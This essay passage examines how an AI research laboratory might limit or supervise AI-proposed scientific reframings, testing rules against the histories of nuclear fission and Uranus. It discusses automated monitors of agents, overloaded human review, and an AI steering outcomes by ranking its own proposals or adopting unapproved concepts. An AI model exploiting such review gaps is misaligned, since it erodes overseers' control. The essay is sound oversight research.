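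A Scientist AI therefore cannot act, but it can still revise its probabilities. Requiring approval from a person for every revision would be pointless, since the AI is designed to learn from data. People would decide what to do with its answers, and that decision can be a yes or no. They could also ask for a warning when the established theory's probability fell below, say, 0.5, though this is another stipulated threshold.

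If it works, the design directly addresses the worry about goal-directed planning. But it had not been built when Bengio and colleagues proposed it, and it may be hard to train a very capable AI that has no goals at all. Even then, if a laboratory repeatedly asks the AI which action would best achieve some result and always follows its recommendation, the two together will behave much like a planner. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough, so the threshold would apply to harm instead of novelty.

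In the mid-2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an older idea, which he called a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI, on Arbital, a website that explained topics in AI alignment. People would build the AI from algorithms they understood, get its capability mostly from a very large number of computers, and watch it continuously. The AI would not modify itself much. This takes away the AI's power over its own design but doesn't restrict it in most of the other rows of the imagined laboratory's table.

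Yudkowsky thought this would make several problems much simpler, including how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. The AI would give up whatever ability it could have gained by self-improvement, and he did not know whether it could keep up with others. He also warned that intending to build such an AI isn't enough. People can't rewire their brains, but they invented calculators and no longer had to do arithmetic the way their brains did it. An AI that can't change its code might similarly change how it reasons by making a tool or a notation. Its methods and its design are therefore harder to separate than they appear in the table.

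Today's language models meet only part of the description. People understand the procedure that trains them, but understand the resulting models much less well. "Self-improvement" is also ambiguous if an AI works on its successor. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. A model that helps to write the next model's training code doesn't modify itself, but over several generations the effect may be similar. A rule about an AI's own design should therefore also cover the design of its successors.

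### Autonomy comes in degrees too

The objector can make the same argument from small steps about autonomy instead of novelty. If it's safe for a person to study each proposal for 60 minutes, it's safe to study it for 59, and so on down to zero, with no natural break between careful supervision and none.

Anthropic's data on its own staff show a gradual change of this sort. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a session with its coding tool Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3. No one had to formally approve the change. The tool's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so people may have intervened less because it made fewer mistakes. But we can't tell from the number of interventions alone whether people were right to trust the tool more or were just paying less attention.

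So the second reply doesn't get rid of the continuum. A person either has the authority to sign or doesn't, but can review a proposal more or less carefully before signing. This is still an improvement for the designer, because a laboratory has more control over how its staff review proposals than over how novelty is distributed in nature. It can set a minimum time for each review and have a second person repeat some reviews without seeing the first verdict.

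### Adoption that nobody decides

An AI may start to reason with a concept without any recorded decision to adopt it. This is partly unavoidable, because an AI can't argue that a new definition of corrosion would be useful unless it works out what follows from the definition, and by then it is already thinking with the concept. An AI that is allowed to propose new concepts must therefore also be allowed to adopt them temporarily in its reasoning.

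Requiring a signature can control only what becomes the official basis of later work. That control is still useful because most current language models don't change their learned parameters in ordinary use, so a concept formed during one task carries over to the next through notes, shared files or later training on the model's output. A laboratory can require approval at those points and start each new task from the approved framework. The protection is weaker when a single task lasts for weeks, since a concept formed on the first day may influence everything the AI does afterward.

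The laboratory can also look for concepts that nobody approved by giving the same 200 test questions to the AI that has been working on a project and to a fresh copy that has only the approved document. If two fresh copies usually disagree with each other on about 4 questions, but the working AI disagrees with a fresh copy on 30, something in the working AI's notes has probably changed its reasoning. The test won't identify the concept, and it will miss any change that doesn't affect the answers.

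### Approval without understanding

Human approval gives little protection if the reviewer doesn't understand the proposal. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposals are harmful. A reviewer who understands them rejects 8 of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 5 of the others, or 13 in all. A second reviewer, who can't follow the proposals, rejects 13 at random, which on average catches only 1.3 of the harmful ones. Both have the same rejection rate, but the laboratory can tell them apart by including some proposals with known faults and counting how many of those faults each one finds.

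People may gradually lose their understanding while the work goes well. Anthropic quotes an employee who sometimes realises, on days when everything breaks, that they no longer know what they have been doing. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. In a retrospective test, such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so human approval was already imperfect when people wrote the code themselves.

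A reviewer who often sees the AI do better also has a reason to stop checking. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude judged that Claude Mythos Preview had the better suggestion 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Someone who remembered only the first group would defer to the AI too often.

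One safeguard is to have the reviewer make a prediction from the proposal before signing it. For Ohm's law, the reviewer might have to predict that doubling the resistance at the same voltage halves the current. A reviewer who can't work out a proposal's consequences isn't ready to adopt it. The drawback is that the framework can change only as fast as people learn, so some good proposals will wait a long time.

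### More proposals than people can read

Reviewers may receive more proposals than they can read, even if they understand every one they do read. Suppose five reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on proposals and need two hours for each. Together they can review 75 a week. If an AI submits 500 a week, 4,250 will be waiting after ten weeks, and the reviewers would need more than a year to clear them even if no more arrived.

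Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second automated system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per thousand. If that is right, people see roughly one in every one or two million transcripts through this system. This isn't the share of research that people review, because the system looks for dangerous behaviour rather than new concepts, and staff also see the agents' work in the course of their own. But it shows that a company running this many agents can't have people read most of what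 they do.

Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up only part of a process. If review takes a share *r* of a project's time and AI makes everything else *a* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / (r + (1 − r)/a)

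If review takes 10 per cent of a project's time and AI does everything else 50 times faster, the whole project goes about 8.5 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the speedup will stay below 10 times. Halving the review time would raise that limit to 20, so a laboratory under competitive pressure has a strong reason to cut review.

If proposals that nobody has read stay unadopted, an overloaded review board slows research but doesn't transfer any authority to the AI. Clinical trials in the United States have the opposite default. A company may generally begin a trial of a new drug 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This is reasonable if the agency has enough staff to find the worst applications within a month. Under the same rule, an AI's reframings would enter the framework simply because an overloaded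 board was too busy to read them.

Somebody also has to choose which proposals people read. If the AI ranks 1,000 of its own proposals and people read only the top 20, people still decide among those 20, but the AI has already rejected the other 980. It can then influence the direction of the framework without adopting any of them itself. People could choose the ranking criteria and read a random sample of those it rejected. The sample would show whether the ranking leaves out a particular kind of proposal, although some good ideas would still go unread.

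A long queue also encourages researchers to use an AI that doesn't have to wait. After OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Use by other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI's researchers seem to have moved much of their work to models with fewer restrictions. If a laboratory requires signatures for only one of its AIs, much of the reframing will probably move to the others.

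## Test the rules on past research: fission and Uranus

No laboratory has applied rules like these to an AI long enough to learn what they prevent. A designer can still test them on past research by asking at each step what a careful reviewer would have decided with the knowledge of the time. Two test cases are the discovery of nuclear fission, which led to weapons in less than seven years, and the discovery of Uranus, which harmed nobody.

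The trial compares four rules. The step limit caps the novelty of each piece of work, and the total limit caps its distance from the reference framework, here the nuclear physics of late 1933. The human approval rule requires leading nuclear physicists to approve every reframing. The danger check tests whether a result makes something harmful feasible, regardless of how novel the result is.

### Uranium from 1934 to 1939

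In 1934 the heaviest known element was uranium, with an atomic number (the number of protons in its nucleus) of 92. That year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons, and 47 of the first 68 became radioactive. Uranium produced at least five kinds of radioactivity, each with its own half-life (the time in which half of a substance decays).

In *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* (1934), Fermi reported that a substance with a 13-minute half-life was neither uranium nor any of eight other elements from lead upwards. He suggested that it might be element 93, though he had not excluded any of the 81 elements below lead. He thought it premature to say exactly which decays had occurred, but most of his colleagues ignored his caution and congratulated him.

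They had a good reason to look only for elements near uranium. After a neutron hit a nucleus, the nucleus might keep it, eject a proton, or eject an alpha particle, which consists of two protons and two neutrons. George Gamow's theory of radioactive decay implied that nothing larger could escape.

Later that year the chemist Ida Noddack objected that several much lighter elements would also have passed Fermi's chemical test. She suggested that the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Holden, 1989) reports that physicists thought this incompatible with the known laws of physics, and that nobody, including Noddack, tested it. Yet when Aristid von Grosse suggested that the 13-minute substance was only protactinium, element 91, Lise Meitner and Otto Hahn in Berlin tested the idea and disproved it.

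Hanne Andersen, a philosopher of science, studied this difference in *Categorization, Anomalies and the Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1996) and gives a shorter account in a chapter of *Models of Discovery and Creativity* (Meheus and Nickles, 2009). She argues that scientists classify things by their similarities, and that some surprises disturb the classification more than others. Element 93 filled a place that physicists already expected to fill, and protactinium already had a place. A nucleus that broke into large pieces had none, so accepting it meant changing the principles behind the whole classification.

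In 1938 Irène Curie and Pavle Savitch in Paris described a product of uranium with a 3.5-hour half-life. They first thought it behaved like thorium, then found that it mostly accompanied lanthanum (element 57) in chemical separations. They took it for actinium (element 89), which is chemically similar to lanthanum. Holden thinks it may have been a mixture of lanthanum and yttrium, both much lighter than uranium. Curie remarked that year that she sometimes thought her bombarded uranium contained every chemical element.

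Hahn and Fritz Strassmann repeated the work and found products that they took for radium, element 88. They had used barium, element 56, to carry them out of solution, because radium and barium have similar chemistry. They then tried to separate the two. When barium bromide crystallises slowly, radium collects in the first crystals. Radium from another source did this, but the new substance stayed evenly spread through the barium. Their paper, *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (Hahn and Strassmann, 1939), reached its journal on 22 December 1938. In it they wrote that as chemists they ought to call the new substance barium, but that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet bring themselves to take "such a drastic step".

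Hahn had also written to Meitner, who had escaped from Germany that summer. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation over Christmas. According to Libby's *Meitner & Frisch On Nuclear Fission*, they did so during a walk in the Swedish woods. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid, which can stretch and divide. Their paper, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, appeared in February 1939. Frisch's companion paper, *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939), called the process "fission" and put the energy released at about 200 million electronvolts per nucleus. By comparison, burning a carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts.

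Physicists still had to find out what happened to the spare neutrons. A uranium-238 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 147 of them. The heaviest stable forms of barium and krypton, two elements whose protons add up to uranium's 92, contain 82 and 50, or 132 in total, so the fragments start with at least 15 too many. Meitner and Frisch expected neutrons in the fragments to turn into protons, removing the excess. In March 1939 Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski in Paris reported that fission also releases some neutrons, and in April they estimated about 3.5 for each fission. These neutrons could split more nuclei, so a chain reaction looked possible.

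### What a reviewer would have decided

The entries below are for a nuclear physicist who has read everything published by the date in question. "Review" means the case falls in the review band.

| Step | Step limit | Total limit | Human approval | Danger check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934: Fermi suggests element 93 | Allow | Allow | Sign | No warning |
| 1934: Noddack suggests that the nucleus broke up | Stop | Stop | Refuse | Possible warning |
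| 1938: Curie and Savitch describe the 3.5-hour product | Allow | Allow | Nothing to sign | No warning |
| December 1938: Hahn and Strassmann find barium | Allow the experiment, review the conclusion | Review | Wait | Possible warning |
| February 1939: Meitner and Frisch propose fission | Review | Stop | Sign | Warning |
| Spring 1939: the Paris group finds loose neutrons | Allow | Depends on the reference | Nothing to sign | Strong warning |

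The last row is the most awkward for any rule based on novelty, because its conclusion was probably the least novel in the table but brought the danger closest. Once physicists had accepted fission, finding how many neutrons it releases was an ordinary puzzle with a definite answer, which the Paris group could look for with known methods.

Several other entries are open to argument, starting with whether Noddack made a proposal that a rule could apply to. Historians disagree about this even with hindsight. Andersen's chapter quotes one who calls her paper a recipe for discovering fission and another who denies that it was a prediction, because she didn't think the idea worth testing herself. A step limit on finished research would not have affected her speculation, which appeared in a critical article. Under a limit on ideas, the reviewer would have stopped it.

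The human approval column contains two mistakes in 1934. Physicists approved the false claim of element 93 and rejected Noddack's correct one. Both decisions were understandable, since element 93 agreed with everything they knew and Noddack offered no experiment or mechanism. But approving the unsurprising claim led to more errors. By 1938 the Berlin group had added elements 94, 95 and 96, and had to fit the rest of the uranium products around them. In their second paper of 1939, Hahn and Strassmann considered the barium proved but still kept these elements. Physicists later withdrew the old claims, and other researchers discovered the real elements beyond uranium with better evidence.

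Noddack's practical suggestion was that Fermi compare his substance with all the known elements. Instead of signing or refusing, a better board could have ordered that test in 1934 without letting anyone build on her idea. A laboratory can likewise let an AI try out an assumption before adopting it. A chemist on the board would have helped, since the gap Noddack had noticed was in the chemistry.

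The barium case is difficult because Hahn and Strassmann reported the result but left others to explain it. Their substance was barium by every chemical test, but according to nuclear physics it could not be barium. As with phlogiston, the anomaly did not show which part of the framework to change, and Andersen (2006), in *How to recognize intruders in your niche*, argues that this is true of anomalies in general. The experiment was orthodox, but its result undermined the framework. A step limit on methods would therefore have allowed the paper, while one on conclusions might have held it back.

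Sources also differ on how large a step Meitner and Frisch took. Andersen, Barker and Chen, in *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, call fission "clearly a revolutionary development", at odds with conventional wisdom. Tweney (2006), reviewing the book, explains their view that accepting Noddack's idea in 1934 would have meant rebuilding the physicists' whole conceptual structure. But by 1939 physicists had developed the liquid-drop picture, and the barium result gave them a reason to give up one constraint, on the size of what a nucleus can emit, and keep the rest. So almost the same claim, that the nucleus breaks into large pieces, was a huge step in 1934 and a more moderate one in 1939. The table therefore has "stop" for 1934 and "review" for 1939.

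The total limit doesn't benefit from this, since its reference is still the physics of 1933. The reviewer stops both fission and the neutron measurement, because any work that assumes fission is just as far from that reference. This is the only novelty rule in the trial that might have stopped the last step. But physicists accepted fission within weeks. If a laboratory had updated its reference to match the field, it would have allowed the measurement. If it had refused to update, its researchers would have had to keep working on elements that did not exist.

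### Could anyone have seen the danger in 1934?

The "possible warning" beside Noddack's name rests on a calculation that physicists could already do. Two fragments of a nucleus both carry positive charge, so they repel each other. The energy they gain as they fly apart is about:

E = 1.44 × Z₁ × Z₂ / d

Here *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are their atomic numbers, *d* is the distance between their centres when they separate, in femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres), and *E* is the energy in millions of electronvolts. For barium and krypton 15 femtometres apart, *E* is 1.44 × 56 × 36 / 15, or about 194 million electronvolts, close to Frisch's figure. A reviewer who took Noddack's suggestion seriously could have got a similar answer in an afternoon.

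That answer alone would not have been alarming. Fermi's source emitted about a million neutrons a second, and even if every neutron had split a nucleus, the total power would have been about 0.00003 watts. The danger depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If a process begins with a million fissions and runs for a hundred rounds, the last round has about 27 fissions when *k* is 0.9 and about 14 billion when *k* is 1.1.

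This research had a sharp threshold at *k* = 1, where the harm could suddenly become much greater. But that threshold was in neutron multiplication, and nothing on the scale of novelty corresponds to it. In the spring of 1939, nobody knew whether a real mass of uranium could cross the threshold, since many neutrons escape or get absorbed without causing fission.

One physicist, Leo Szilard, had been checking for this danger all along. He thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before Fermi began his neutron experiments, and took out a patent that he arranged to keep secret. He then looked for an element that would sustain a chain reaction, but by the end of 1938 he had found none and was ready to give up. Although he was asking the right question, he could not answer it correctly without the idea of fission.

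A direct check for danger therefore depends on the framework too. From 1934 to 1938, reviewers would have assessed the hazards of element 93 and later of radium, but the uranium samples contained neither in the way researchers supposed. Researchers could also misread their instruments. When Meitner asked a colleague, Gottfried von Droste, to look for the alpha particles that would accompany radium, huge pulses kept sending the beam off his screen. He blamed static electricity and covered the sample with thin foil, which stopped the pulses. According to Holden, they came from fission fragments. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if its monitoring software discards signals that don't match any known type of fault.

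The danger check was still the most useful rule at the end, when the others helped least. Early in 1939 Szilard urged physicists in other laboratories to keep neutron results secret, but the Paris group published anyway. Several laboratories were racing to make the same measurement, so a correct warning in one place was not enough, and a limit on novelty there would have worked no better.

It isn't even clear which delays would have been good. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, thinks the missteps that delayed the discovery until the eve of the Second World War probably changed the course of history. If someone had followed up Noddack's suggestion in 1934, governments would have known about fission for five years before the war began. The neglect of her idea may have been lucky, but nobody ignored it because they thought it was dangerous.

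### Uranus: a star, a comet, then a planet

Between 1690 and 1781 astronomers recorded Uranus at least seventeen times and took it for a star. Kuhn mentions one of the best observers of the period, who saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. Uranus takes 84 years to go round the sun, so on average it moves only about a hundredth of a degree a day, or about four degrees a year, which is eight times the width of the full moon. An observer who compared each night only with the one before could easily miss the motion.

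In 1781 William Herschel looked at the same object through a better telescope, which he had built himself, and saw a disc, which was unusual for a star. He kept watching, found that it moved, and announced that it was a comet. Astronomers tried for months to fit its motion to a comet's orbit. Then Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet.

A reviewer in 1781 would have had little trouble with any of the four rules. The comet was routine, since astronomers found new ones regularly. The planet went beyond routine, because nobody on record had discovered one before, but it did not change what the word "planet" meant. It was a new instance of a known kind, which Thagard ranks as the mildest conceptual change. A strict step limit might have sent it for review, but the total limit would have allowed it. People could have withheld approval until they had calculated the orbit, as they did in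 practice. The wait would have done little harm, and the danger check would have found nothing.

Kuhn nevertheless counts this as a minor change of paradigm, because it changed what astronomers were ready to see. After 1801 they found many small planets, or asteroids, with ordinary telescopes, twenty by his count in the first half of the century. He admits that the evidence linking these discoveries to the paradigm change is equivocal. If he is right, one small reframing prepared the way for a long run of discoveries, which eventually led astronomers to set up a separate category for small bodies, and this accumulation of changes did no harm.

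The closest match for Lexell's planet in the fission case is Fermi's element 93. Each claimed to extend a known series by one member, the planets beyond Saturn and the elements beyond uranium. A reviewer who graded only novelty would have given them similar scores. But Fermi's experiment was already splitting uranium nuclei, although he misidentified the products. No step limit would have allowed Lexell's work and blocked Fermi's, and a limit low enough to block the neutron measurement of 1939 would also have blocked Lexell's work.

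A defender of novelty limits can reply that fission itself was a very novel idea, and that without it nobody could have looked for the neutrons that fission releases. A rule that kept everyone from the idea would have kept everyone from the chain reaction. This makes the step limit more useful than the last row of the table suggests, because a routine but dangerous step can depend on an earlier novel one. The rule would work best if nobody but the restricted AI could take the novel step. In 1939, restricting one AI would have caused a delay of a few weeks at most, because Hahn and Strassmann had published the barium result and physicists in several countries could interpret it.

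### Two cases chosen with hindsight

The comparison refutes the claim that more novel research is always more dangerous, but two cases are too few to show how often novelty and danger go together. If two cases differ in both, the correlation between novelty and danger is exactly 1 or −1, whatever is true of science in general.

The two cases were also not chosen at random. Fission is famous because of what followed it, and Uranus was included because Kuhn discussed it and its discovery harmed no one. Astronomy may be a safe subject. A rule that restricted nuclear physics and not astronomy would have done better on this pair than any novelty score, but few people would have proposed it in time. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933.

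The imaginary reviewer has a similar weakness. Anyone who fills in the table today knows that Noddack was right, so they will struggle to judge her suggestion as a physicist of 1934 would have. Knowing about the bomb also makes the warnings seem more obvious. For example, it is hard to see 200 million electronvolts as a curiosity about a single nucleus.

An AI might also behave differently from these researchers. Noddack knew chemistry, Gamow's theory belonged to physics, and Hahn and Meitner had to exchange letters to combine the two. An AI that had learned both subjects might have noticed the conflict much sooner, or it might have learned the physicists' confidence along with their theory. It could also move faster, and even the physicists left little time for review. About five weeks passed between Meitner and Frisch's paper and the report of loose neutrons, so a monthly review board would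 have had one meeting to react.

A larger trial could correct some of these faults. Picking papers at random would be wasteful, because dangerous discoveries are rare. If one paper in 500 led to serious danger, a random sample of 200 would have a 67 per cent chance of containing none. Medical researchers who study rare diseases start from the patients and compare each with similar healthy people. A designer could likewise take twenty discoveries that proved dangerous and match each with five harmless ones from the same field and year. Reviewers would grade all 120 for novelty, using only documents from before the outcome was known. Ideally, they would never have studied the history of the fields they graded. If the dangerous discoveries scored no higher than the harmless ones, designers would have little reason to limit novelty.
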